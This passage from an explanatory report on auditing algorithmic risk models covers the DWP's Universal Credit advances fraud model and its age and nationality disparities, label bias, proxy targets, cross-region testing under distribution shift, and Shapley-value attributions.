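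DWP expresses both as relative likelihoods, dividing the share in one group by the share in a comparison group. The comparison group is always the largest one, such as people aged 35 to 44. A value of 1 means the two groups fared equally. DWP tests each difference for statistical significance and calls it "notable" if the value lies outside 0.80 to 1.25. The lower limit comes from the four-fifths rule, which American agencies apply to hiring, and the upper limit is 1 ÷ 0.80.

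| Group | Compared with | Relative likelihood of referral | Relative likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
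| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Every difference is statistically significant except the 0.97 for non-UK nationals. The figure of 49.24 should be treated with caution because people aged 66 and over made up only 0.1% of the data. They can get Universal Credit only through a younger partner or after moving from tax credits, an older benefit.

The results for people aged 45 to 65 fit the pattern the outcome test is designed to detect. The model referred people aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but the referrals were correct only 58% as often. DWP accepted that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" for the older groups.

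The figures for nationality are harder to interpret. The model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and the referrals were correct about equally often. A model with the same threshold for everyone would produce this result if more of the requests made in the name of non-UK nationals were fraudulent. The outcome test therefore shows no sign of a lower threshold for non-UK nationals, although a difference in the spread of risk could be hiding one. Honest non-UK nationals still carried a heavier burden, because each request from a non-UK national was at least 2.27 times as likely to lead to a mistaken referral. The model referred more of their requests, and at least as large a share of those referrals were wrong.

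### Problems with the department's yardsticks

DWP considers a result good when both measures move in the same direction. It therefore approved the results for couples, because the model referred them less often than single people and their referrals were only 0.24 times as likely to be correct. By Becker's reasoning, that low ratio is a stronger warning than the result for people aged 55 to 65. DWP also approved the result for people who reported an illness, even though their referrals were correct only 0.55 times as often.

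A good model can fail the same rule. If one group makes more fraudulent requests, a model that applies the same threshold to everyone will refer that group more often, but the group's hit rate may be no higher. DWP interprets a higher hit rate as a sign that fraud is more common in a group, but the hit rate covers only the requests the model referred.

The 0.80 to 1.25 band also has weaknesses, because the result can change with the comparison group and with how a tester words the outcome. The hit rate for people aged 45 to 54 is 0.86 times that of people aged 35 to 44, which is inside the band, but only 0.70 times that of people aged 25 to 34 (0.86 ÷ 1.22), which is outside it. In the claims model, South claimants are three times as likely as North claimants to be flagged, which is far outside the band. But 91% of South claimants avoid a flag, compared with 97% of North claimants, and that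 ratio of 0.94 is inside the band.

The department could test only one characteristic that it classed as protected, age. It asks claimants optional questions about the others but uses the answers only when at least 70% of people have given them, and too few of the claimants referred by the model had done so. It classed nationality as unprotected, which is doubtful because the Equality Act 2010 includes nationality in its definition of race. It also warned readers not to use its figures on couples and illness as substitutes for figures on marriage and disability.

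### The control group and the case for keeping the model

DWP also sends its staff a random sample of requests that the model rated low risk. It does not tell them how the model rated any request, or whether the model referred it, so they cannot simply defer to the model. The sample shows how much fraud the model misses. Combined with a random sample of high-risk requests, it also serves as a control group. Requests that the model rated high risk were 2.9 times as likely to prove fraudulent as those in the control group.

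The department says it combines the two samples "in equal proportions", which must mean it takes the same percentage of high-risk and low-risk requests. If half the control group were high-risk requests, its fraud rate would be at least half that of the referrals, and the ratio could not exceed 2.

This ratio is central to DWP's case for keeping the model. The department argues that asking every applicant for evidence would burden far more honest people, and that doing nothing would let fraudsters take public money. When staff approved a referred request, the referral had delayed payment by a median of one day. Applicants who are refused can make a new request, and the refusal does not decide their Universal Credit claim. DWP adds that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so their requests may look like honest ones from a particular group. It found "minimal concerns" of discrimination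 and decided to keep using the model but retrain it to reduce the mismatches for age and nationality.

The control group is the strongest part of this case, but an average ratio of 2.9 can hide groups for whom the model works badly. Suppose couples make up a fifth of referrals. The average would still be about 2.9 if referrals of single people were 3.4 times as likely to prove fraudulent as control-group requests and referrals of couples only 0.8 times as likely. A flagged couple would then be less likely to be committing fraud than a randomly chosen applicant. Fraud may be rarer among couples in general, so flagged couples should be compared with couples in the control group. Publishing this like-for-like ratio for each group would show whether flags help staff find fraud in that group.

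DWP's other evidence is weaker. The median delay was one day, but many of the people referred could still have faced long delays. DWP also counts a refusal as confirmed fraud, so the hit rate depends partly on the staff who decide. They do not see the model's rating, but they do review the applicant's details. If staff distrusted foreign applicants, they would refuse more of those applicants' requests, and the model's referrals of non-UK nationals would look more accurate than they were.

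### The critics' case

Some critics doubt that the model achieves enough to justify its effects. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter from the department's most senior official to MPs, put the model's direct savings at less than £5 million over three years. In that time staff refused about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) works this out as less than 0.2% of advances a year, and reports that DWP did not clarify whether the savings exceeded the model's cost. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told a sister publication that the figures raise questions about whether the model is proportionate.

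DWP says the model contributed to a fall of more than half in advances fraud, but this is difficult to check. Schofield said that the department has no formal programme of random enquiries into advances and infers the level of fraud from wider statistics. Its estimate for 2024–25 was between zero and £60 million, which overlaps with its estimate of £20 million to £85 million for 2021–22. The department also introduced other controls during this period. The model's control group could in principle provide a direct estimate, if it is large enough.

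In evidence quoted by Trendall, Amnesty International argued that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination" while using this as an excuse. DWP has published a transparency record for the model but withheld 17 of its fields, saying the details could help fraudsters. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* calls for a halt to any tool with unexplained bias.

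Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee* names older people, people with disabilities and people of certain nationalities as victims of discrimination. The published 2024–25 figures support the concern about older people. However, the model referred people who reported an illness only 0.37 times as often as others, which suggests the opposite for people with disabilities, although an illness is not always a disability.

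As in Amsterdam, halting the model would not necessarily make the system fairer. Before the model, DWP required all Universal Credit claimants to attend an appointment in person, according to its transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. Returning to that requirement would spread the burden more evenly but increase it for most people.

### What followed in 2026

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain after Brexit, looked into claims that the model discriminated by nationality. It visited DWP and saw confidential information. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that it closed the case in August 2026 with no further action, satisfied that "nationality, or similar" was not a risk factor in the model. The IMA also concluded that citizens of the EU, Norway,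 Iceland and Liechtenstein faced no increased risk of disadvantage.

Even with nationality left out, the model could still use proxies for it, and DWP's figures show that it referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals. The IMA could still be right about EU citizens, because DWP's figure combines all foreign nationals, and some groups may have been referred much less often than others. Separate referral rates for EU citizens would help show whether it is right.

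According to Trendall, DWP planned to describe the retraining in an "effectiveness assessment" of the model. DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) is about that assessment. The department sent the letter to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee on 10 July, and the committee published it on 3 September.

In October the opposition MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, how many of those referrals were upheld, and what the rates were for each protected characteristic. The government's reply, in Spencer and Greenwood (2026), *Social Security Benefits*, gave none of these figures and said that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The department apparently does not count an employee's review of an advance request as an investigation.

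By November DWP was testing a model that helps choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Staff had reviewed 1.15 million claims in these Targeted Case Reviews by March 2025, saving an estimated £581 million, as the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* reports. A smaller share of claims turned out to be wrong than DWP had expected, which gives it a reason to want better targeting. If it continues to choose some claims at random, it can measure from the start whether the model does better than random selection for each group.

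### How past investigations shape the labels

The advances model learned from "historic Advances outcome data", according to DWP's transparency record. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* describes the training data as past claimant records and fraud referrals. The Stack's *Don’t worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs* reports MPs' warning that a model trained on historical data can take on human biases. This can happen even when investigators make no mistakes, if an agency looks harder for fraud in some places than in others.

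Suppose the benefits agency has in the past investigated 10% of South claims and 2.5% of North claims, choosing them at random within each region. Its investigators always reach the right answer, but the agency records every claim they did not investigate as honest. For every 10,000 claims in each region, the records look like this:

| | South | North |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 200 | 200 |
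| Claims investigated | 1,000 | 250 |
| Frauds found | 20 | 5 |
| Frauds recorded as honest | 180 | 195 |
| Recorded fraud rate | 0.20% | 0.05% |

Fraud is equally common in the two regions, but the records show four times as much in the South. A model trained on these labels learns to predict recorded fraud, which is a tenth of real fraud in the South and a fortieth in the North. If the agency flags every claim with a predicted risk above 1%, it flags South claims with a real risk above 10%, but North claims only above 40%.

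Tests that use the same labels will not reveal the problem. In both regions, about 1% of held-out claims with a predicted risk of 1% are labelled "fraud", so the model appears to treat the regions equally. Even an outcome test limited to claims near the threshold would find nothing wrong. Using postcode would also improve the model's measured accuracy, which might persuade a court that the agency needs it.

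Two other tests would expose the fault. The postcode swap uses no labels, so it would still show that decisions depend on where claimants live. The agency could also repeat the outcome test using new investigations of every flagged claim. Near the threshold, investigators would find fraud in about 10% of South claims and 40% of North claims.

Without such checks, the gap can sustain itself. Suppose the regions are equal in size and the agency allocates next year's 1,250 investigations in proportion to recorded fraud. The South had 20 of the 25 recorded frauds, so it gets 1,000 investigations and the North gets 250. Investigators again find 20 frauds in the South and five in the North, so the figures seem to justify the same allocation every year.

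### Investigating at random

In this example, the agency can correct the labels by treating uninvestigated claims as unknown. Of the claims it investigated, 20 out of 1,000 were fraudulent in the South and 5 out of 250 in the North, which is 2% in both. This works because the agency chose claims at random within each region. If investigators had followed tip-offs and hunches, the investigated claims might have been much more likely to be fraudulent than the rest, perhaps by a different amount in each region.

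The general remedy is therefore to investigate some claims at random, whatever the model's scores. To measure a fraud rate of 2% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, the agency needs about 750 random claims from each region. In each region, it can expect to find 15 frauds and investigate 735 honest people. If it investigated 750 flagged claims instead, it would find about 200 frauds, at the claims model's overall hit rate of 27%. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many random claims.

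The agency can reduce the cost by giving riskier claims a higher chance of investigation, provided that every claim has some chance and the agency records it. For example, it might investigate all 540 flagged claims and a random 5% of the 9,460 unflagged ones, then count each fraud found among the unflagged claims 20 times. However, this makes the estimate of missed fraud imprecise. The unflagged claims contain 56 frauds, so a 5% sample would include about three, but it could easily include none or six, giving an estimate of zero or 120.

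Large-scale random checks are already routine in Britain. DWP measures fraud and error by sampling five or six benefits each year, which accounted for 91% of its benefit spending in 2025–26, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). The sampled cases could also help test a fraud model if there were enough of them from each group.

Random checks may be unfair to people who are under no suspicion, but they spread the burden evenly. An agency can also limit that burden, for instance by comparing records it already holds before asking the claimant for anything.

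Random selection does not correct investigators' judgement, though. DWP counts an overpayment as fraud when it suspects fraudulent intent, and as claimant error when it does not. It put fraud at £6.8 billion in 2025–26 and claimant error at £2.0 billion. An official who assumes dishonesty more readily in some people than in others will produce biased labels even from a random sample. Amsterdam's investigators may have produced biased labels in this way. The National Audit Office also disputes some of DWP's labels. It argues that when DWP overpays someone because it failed to use its own records of their other benefits, the mistake is DWP's, not the claimant's.

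To check for such bias, the agency could give a second investigator a sample of files with names and addresses removed. If the second investigator finds fraud in fewer of the South files than the original labels show, but agrees with the labels on the North files, the original labels are suspect.

### When the label measures the wrong thing

A label can be accurate and still be a poor measure of what an organisation cares about. The best-known example is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a measure of how much care the patient needed. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in *Science* in 2019 that, as a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same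 score. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

Removing this disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so it would have passed a test scored on costs. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) describe it as "competently predicting the wrong thing". They argue that auditors should ask who chose the target and what alternatives were considered, because auditors who take the target for granted may certify an unequal policy.

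A benefits agency could make a similar mistake by training its model on how much money was recovered after each investigation. That amount depends partly on fraud, but also on whether people have savings and whether they appeal. The model might learn to flag people who pay without appealing, including some who owed nothing.

Obermeyer and colleagues could detect the problem because they had patients' medical records as well as their costs. The benefits agency would need a similar second measure for a random sample of claims, such as a full review of each claimant's income and entitlement. It could then check whether North and South claimants with the same score had been overpaid by the same amount on average.

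## Testing a model in a region it was not trained on

Suppose the agency takes over benefits in a third region, the East, and wants to use the claims model there. The move is a natural test of whether the model decides for the right reasons, because a shortcut that works in the regions it was trained on may fail elsewhere. Hiding wages creates a mismatch with tax records wherever employers report what they pay. But if a bank branch in the South has many fraud reports because a gang used it, that doesn't help predict fraud at branches in the East. The model should therefore keep working after the move if it relies mainly on the mismatch, and get worse if it relies on the branch.

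A model that relies on the wrong evidence can still do well in a new region. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, point out that a model for finding collapsed lungs on X-rays may learn to recognise the chest tubes that doctors use to treat them. Such a model could do well at every hospital and still miss patients who have not yet been treated. A model that relies on good evidence can also do worse in a new region because that evidence is less reliable there. For example, a tax mismatch is weaker evidence of fraud where many employers file late.

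### Leaving one region out

An agency with data from several regions can run this test before it moves the model anywhere. The procedure is called leave-one-region-out testing.

1. Set aside every claim from one region. These claims must not influence the training, the choice of inputs or the threshold.
2. Remove inputs that merely name the region. *Profile-Based Auditing of Domestic Violence Survey Selection Across South Asia* (2026) did this in a test across five countries, so that the model could not exploit an artificial category for the missing country. For the same reason, the agency should drop postcode, because the model's response to a postcode it has never seen is arbitrary.
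3. Train a model on the other regions, fix its threshold and score the claims set aside.
4. Train a local model on part of the missing region's claims, then run both models on the rest.
5. Repeat with each region in turn and report every result, since an average can hide one bad failure.

Comparing the imported model with a local model shows how much performance the imported model has lost. If both do badly, the inputs may contain little information about fraud in that region. If the local model does much better, the claims contain information that the imported model doesn't use or uses wrongly. But the local model may do better because it relies on a local shortcut, so a higher score doesn't prove that it decides for better reasons. The labels should come from investigations of randomly chosen claims, or the comparison will partly measure where investigators have looked.

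### Why a random split hides the problem

Developers usually test a model on a random part of their data that they held out from training. Claims from every region then appear in both the training and test data, so a shortcut that helps in training helps just as much in the test. *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?* (2026) measured this effect with data from five African countries. It used R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average yield. R² was 0.22 to 0.38 higher with random splits within countries than with a whole country left out.

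The hospital shortcut that Geirhos and colleagues describe comes from the 2018 pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. They trained a network on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai, then tested it on new images. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, and an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

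| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The mixed test overstates how well the model detects pneumonia because the hospital alone is a strong predictor. Ranking the images by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without looking at them, gives an AUC of 0.861. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 parts, an average of about 36 parts were each enough to identify the hospital with near certainty, so hiding the metal token visible on some scans would not have solved the problem.

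The model did as well in Indiana as it did within either of its own hospitals, so the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 reflects a misleading first figure rather than a failure in Indiana. A further experiment gives better evidence that the shortcut does harm. The researchers built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had that rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia.

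Even a model built for a single site can learn this kind of shortcut. Within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. An agency that works in only one region can therefore leave one local office at a time out of the training data and test the model on that office.

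### A different base rate

Suppose that 0.5% of claims in the East are fraudulent, compared with 2% at home (the North and South together). Suppose also that the claims model's error rates stay the same, so it still catches 72% of fraud and wrongly flags about 4% of honest claims. For 10,000 claims in each place, the results are:

| | Home | East |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 200 | 50 |
| Flagged and fraudulent | 144 | 36 |
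| Flagged but honest | 396 | 402 |
| Hit rate | 26.7% | 8.2% |
| Accuracy | 95.5% | 95.8% |

The hit rate falls by more than two thirds, although the model is exactly as good as before at telling fraudulent claims from honest ones. Accuracy rises slightly, because more of the claims in the East are honest and correctly left unflagged. A drop in hit rate alone therefore does not prove that a model relies on a wrong reason.

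The agency can check whether the base rate is responsible by comparing the share of fraud caught and the false positive rate in the two regions. A change in the base rate alone does not change either. To measure them, the agency has to investigate a random sample of claims in the East, including some that the model did not flag.

### A different mix of cases

A model may be better at some kinds of claim than others, and the new region may have more of the difficult kind. Suppose that 180 of the 540 flags at home rest mainly on a large tax mismatch and 360 mainly on the bank branch. Each set contains 72 frauds, so the hit rates are 40% and 20%. In the East, only 10% of flags rest on a large mismatch. If each kind of flag were as reliable there as at home, the overall hit rate would fall from 26.7% to 22% (0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 20%). If investigators find a hit rate of 12%, the different mix of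 flags accounts for 4.7 points of the drop, and the other 10 points need another explanation.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, write this calculation as

E₁[*ℓ*] − E₀[*ℓ*] = (E₁[*Z*₀] − E₀[*Z*₀]) + E₁[*Z*₁ − *Z*₀].

Here *ℓ* is the error on a case, and E₀ and E₁ are averages over the home cases and the new region's cases. *Z*₀ and *Z*₁ are the average errors for cases with given inputs, at home and in the new region. The bracketed term is the effect of the mix of cases, and the last term is the change in error for cases with the same inputs.

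An average can also hide a large drop in performance for a small group. Singh and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital and is 85% accurate at one hospital and 83% at another. The two-point difference might come from a few patients for whom the model has become much worse. Their method first tests whether performance has dropped by more than a chosen limit for any group above a chosen size. If so, it looks for a few inputs whose changes could explain the drop. It keeps each possible explanation until the data rule it out, so a small sample may leave many for an expert to check.

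### Records that mean different things

The same entry can mean different things in different places. In *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Kenya, someone who had built risk models abroad said that people there may see it as good to have no formal credit. A lender that imports a model from a country where most people borrow could mistake a cautious household for a risky one.

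Data preparation can create the same problem. Zheng, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Networked Markets, Fragmented Data*, studied simulated bank transactions that IBM designed for money-laundering research. A common way to prepare such data is to rescale amounts so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1. The largest payment was about $8.0 billion in Germany and $2.1 billion in the United States. If each country rescales its own data, a payment of $1 million gets a value nearly four times as high in the United States as in Germany. Using one scale for all countries reduced the share of laundering that one network missed from 8.6% to 7.1%, but made little difference to the researchers' own model.

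Labels can also differ between hospitals. Mount Sinai's pneumonia labels included cases where the radiologist had mentioned the disease only as a possibility, which may partly explain the hospital's very high pneumonia rate.

The agency can look for such differences by writing a full description of an invented claimant and asking staff in each region to enter it as they normally would. Every region gets the same facts, so any difference between the scores must come from how staff record them. The agency can check the labels by having investigators from the home region judge a sample of East files without seeing the original verdicts.

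### A changed link between inputs and fraud

The remaining possibility is that the records mean the same thing but predict fraud differently. Researchers call this concept shift. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) defines it as a change in P(*Y* | *X*), the chance of each outcome given the inputs, and cites earlier research that found it to be the main cause of worse performance across a wide range of real examples.

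A lower base rate usually changes P(*Y* | *X*) as well, so the agency needs a way to tell the two apart. It can use odds, the number of frauds for each honest claim. If fraud becomes rarer but otherwise looks the same, the odds fall by the same factor for every kind of claim. Going from 2% to 0.5% divides them by about four. The agency can work out the hit rates this would produce and compare them with what investigators find:

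| Main reason for the flag | Home | East, if only the base rate changed | East, found by investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large tax mismatch | 40% | 14% | 14% |
| Bank branch | 20% | 6% | 1% |

The lower base rate fully explains the result for tax mismatches. The result for the branch is much worse than the lower base rate alone would cause, so the branch's link with fraud has weakened.

The agency can measure how much this affects the model's decisions by giving every East claim the same branch, scoring the claims again and flagging the same number as before. If the model then catches more fraud, its reliance on the branch was hurting fraud detection, which is further evidence against using an input the specification already bars. If the weakened input had been the tax mismatch, the agency would have needed better payroll records, because the mismatch is a legitimate reason to flag a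 claim.

The remedy for a drop in performance depends on its cause. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) uses models that predict employment from census data to illustrate three options: reweighting the existing data, adding a missing input and collecting new data in the target region. Reweighting suits a region with a different mix of cases, but it can't correct for a different relationship between the inputs and the outcome, because the existing data contain no examples of that relationship.

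### Recent results from new regions

Zheng and colleagues trained a model to detect money laundering, leaving out one country at a time. Leaving out the United States raised the share of American laundering that the model missed from 5.3% to 9.3%. The share rose from 3.3% to 5.2% for China and from 4.2% to 5.1% for Germany. In all three countries, the false positive rate fell slightly, and AUC fell by less than 0.005 or not at all. The model therefore kept most of its ability to rank transactions, and a lower threshold might have caught some of the missed cases.

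This result is encouraging but weak evidence about real crime. One simulator produced the transactions for every country, so the simulated criminals may have behaved more alike across countries than real ones do. The researchers also copied each cross-border transaction into the data of every country involved. Unless they removed these copies, the training data included some transactions from the country that was meant to be left out.

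Health studies use real records and show larger differences. Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues (2026), in *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models*, predicted anaemia in 68,856 children from 16 countries. Models trained and tested in the same country had AUCs from 0.53 to 0.76, while models trained on the other 15 countries had AUCs from 0.58 to 0.69. Performance depended more on the country than on the type of model. Models trained elsewhere did badly in Liberia, but models trained there scored only 0.53 to 0.67, so much of the difficulty did not come from using a model in a new country.

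Brima and colleagues also trained models on one country at a time and tested them on each of the others. Success in one direction did not guarantee success in the other. Ghana was among the best countries to train on but among the hardest to predict with a model trained elsewhere. A benefits agency should therefore not assume that a model trained in the South will work in the North just because one trained in the North worked in the South.

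*ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* shows why a model needs to be compared with one trained on local data. A model trained on patients from two Dutch hospitals had AUCs of 0.709 and 0.740 there, the same as each hospital's own model. At a third hospital, Amsterdam University Medical Center, it had an AUC of 0.711, while a model trained on that hospital's own patients had 0.765. The imported model was therefore missing a good deal of useful information, even though it scored about as well as it had at the first two hospitals.

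In hiring, the learned pattern may not transfer at all. *Learning about Markets from Models* (2026) tested models that predict whether a new employee will still be in the job after 90 days. When the researchers applied each firm's model to applicants at other firms, the AUCs ranged from 0.473 to 0.514, about the same as guessing. The firms may have been offering very different jobs, so this result alone does not show that the models were deciding for the wrong reasons.

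Developers often skip such tests. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review of models for intensive care, found that only a third of the studies had tested their models on independent data. Where a direct comparison was possible, AUC was often lower on the independent data, by nearly 0.05 to 0.1.

### When invariance guarantees good transfer

It seems plausible that a model unaffected by region would work well in any region. Veitch and colleagues prove a more limited result about counterfactually invariant models, whose output would stay the same if a factor *Z*, and everything that depends on it, had been different. Take the invariant model with the lowest average error in the training data. The theorem gives conditions under which no other invariant model would have a lower average error in the new data:

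- causes and effects are related in the same way in both sets of data;
- the outcome is equally common in both;
- the sets differ only in an unobserved shared cause of *Z* and the outcome, or in the rule that decides which cases enter the data.

These conditions are enough if the outcome causes the inputs, as fraud causes a tax mismatch. If the inputs cause the outcome, the inputs affected by *Z* must also add no information about the outcome once the analyst knows *Z* and the unaffected inputs. In this case, the difference between the datasets must also come from selection alone or from a shared cause alone, and the effect of a shared cause must simply add to the effect of the inputs.

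The theorem could apply to the gang in the South. The gang was a common cause of certain addresses and of fraud, so the link between them disappears when the police break up the gang. If other fraud keeps the overall fraud rate the same, the theorem's guarantee applies to a model that is invariant to address.

The move to the East does not meet the conditions, because fraud is a quarter as common there. The theorem also assumes that every value of *Z* appears in the training data, but the East is a new region. Veitch and colleagues warn against treating *Z* as a label for the place the data came from. The agency could instead choose a factor that varies within every region, such as whether a claimant lives in a city.

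In experiments with Amazon reviews, the researchers changed the strength and direction of the link between a review's sentiment and the label. One ordinary model, which predicted whether readers found a review helpful, did worse than chance when the link was reversed. Models trained towards the appropriate kind of invariance performed much better when the link changed, but were slightly less accurate on the original data.

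Invariance can also discard information that is useful in every region. Region affects the tax mismatch through late payroll filing. Unless the agency records late filing separately, a fully invariant claims model without data on where people live could not use the mismatch, which is its best evidence of fraud in the North, the South and the East.

### One model, local thresholds or local models

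With one model and one threshold, identical claims get identical decisions, but about 11 out of 12 flags in the East would be mistaken. A local threshold can reduce the number of mistaken flags. Suppose the model's scores are accurate estimates of risk at home, and only the base rate differs in the East. To flag claims with a real risk above 10%, the agency would use a threshold of 10% at home and about 31% in the East.

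A claim with a score of 20% would then lead to an investigation in the North, while an identical claim in the East would not. That would make region a reason for the decision. The same policy would require a lower threshold in a region with more fraud, so honest people there would face more investigations because of what their neighbours did. The agency's specification bars this use of location, so the agency's board would have to change the rule openly before adopting local thresholds.

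Zheng and colleagues make a commercial case for local thresholds. Their system learned thresholds between 0.316 and 0.523 for different markets and prevented 79% of simulated losses, compared with 49% under a fixed rule. But the system also learned when to monitor a transaction and when to freeze it, so local thresholds may account for only part of the reduction in losses.

A separate model for each region can learn local patterns, but it needs enough local fraud to learn from. At a base rate of 0.5%, the agency would have to investigate about 40,000 random claims to find 200 frauds. In the simulated laundering data, networks trained separately in each country missed 20% of cases, while the same kind of network trained on all countries together missed 6%. These miss rates do not include false positives, but the network trained on all countries also scored better on a measure that does, at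 0.45 compared with 0.40.

A compromise is to teach a model general patterns from many places and then adjust it with local data. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer*, did this for card payments at Ant International. They trained parts of the model on payment histories and connections between users, without fraud labels, and then trained it on labelled cases from each business. The Hong Kong business had only 732 positive cases for training. With a tenth of the labels, the pretrained model caught 27.75% of risky payments in the highest-scoring 0.5% of payments. The same network without pretraining caught 10.41% with all the labels.

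In another test, Han and colleagues excluded one business's histories from pretraining. Pretraining on other businesses still improved the main performance measure for that business by 34.5%. Such results make a shared model with local training the most promising choice when local fraud cases are scarce. But they do not show which inputs the model relies on, and pretraining could carry a shortcut from one market to another, so the agency would still need to run its invariance tests in each region after local training.

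### Location as a signal of payment fraud

Location can be a much better reason for checking a card payment than for investigating a benefit claim. Someone who steals card details may be far from where the cardholder lives and shops. A bank can compare the location of a purchase with the card's history, but a benefit claimant's postcode allows no similar comparison. The bank can also often settle any doubt within seconds by sending a one-time code.

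Ali, Groß and van Moorsel (2018), in *Investigation of 3-D Secure's Model for Fraud Detection*, tested how a system for checking online card payments responds to location. They made 64 payments with four British cards, some from the United Kingdom and some from Germany. For a cheap purchase with normal browser data, the estimated chance of a refusal was below 5% for payments from the United Kingdom and 50% to 60% for payments from Germany. All the cards belonged to one person, so the exact figures may not apply to other customers.

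The experiment shows that the system responded to location, but it does not show that location helped it find fraud. The cardholder made every payment, so each refusal was a mistake. For payments from Germany, the estimated chance that the system would ask for a password was 20% to 25%, lower than the chance of a refusal. Asking for a password more often, instead of refusing the payment, would be less of a burden on honest travellers and on migrants who use a card from their home country.

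A bank can test whether its fraud model uses location for the right reason by changing the locations in a card's records in two ways. If it moves only the latest purchase abroad, the fraud score may rise, because the purchase no longer fits the card's history. If it moves the purchase, the card's home and its past payments to the same new country, the purchase still fits that history, and the score should stay the same. A higher score in the second case would mean that the model penalises the country itself.

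## Using explanations and stated reasons as evidence

The tests described so far infer a model's reasons from changes in its decisions. Many suppliers also offer an explanation of each decision. For a scoring model such as the claims model, this is usually a feature attribution, which divides the score among the inputs. A language model can generate a written explanation. Either kind can misrepresent what drove the decision, so the agency has to check the explanations too.

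### Dividing a score between two inputs

Many attribution methods use Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a jointly earned sum among the players of a game. Applied to a model, they divide its score among the inputs.

Suppose the claims model gives a South claim a score of 74, which is above the threshold of 70. The agency scores the same claim with a typical North postcode, a typical North branch, and both:

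| Postcode | Branch | Score |
|---|---|---|
| North | North | 50 |
| South | North | 58 |
| North | South | 62 |
| South | South | 74 |

Together, the two South values add 24 points. The postcode adds 8 points if it changes first (50 to 58) and 12 if it changes second (62 to 74). Its Shapley value is the average, 10 points. The branch adds 12 points if it changes first and 16 if it changes second, so its Shapley value is 14.

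With *n* inputs, the Shapley value of input *j* is

φ*ⱼ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*)].

The sum covers every set *S* of the other inputs. *v*(*S*) is the score when the inputs in *S* have the claim's real values and the rest have reference values. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which the inputs in *S*, and no others, come before *j*. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that the number of sets doubles with each extra input. The claims model's five inputs form 32 sets, but 50 inputs would form about a quadrillion, so programs such as SHAP usually estimate the values from a sample.

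According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), only Shapley values satisfy four conditions:

- the attributions add up to the total being divided;
- inputs that always have the same effect get the same credit;
- an input that never changes the score gets none;
- when two models' scores are added together, so are their attributions.

These rules share credit sensibly, but they do not predict what would happen if one input changed. Take the earlier example of a 12-point penalty that applies if either the postcode or the branch is in the South. When both are, the rules assign 6 points to each. If a claim scores 74 and only its postcode changes to North, the score stays at 74 because the branch still triggers the penalty. Someone who subtracted the postcode's 6 points might wrongly conclude that the change would cancel the flag. The attribution does show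 that location matters.

### Correlated inputs and low attributions

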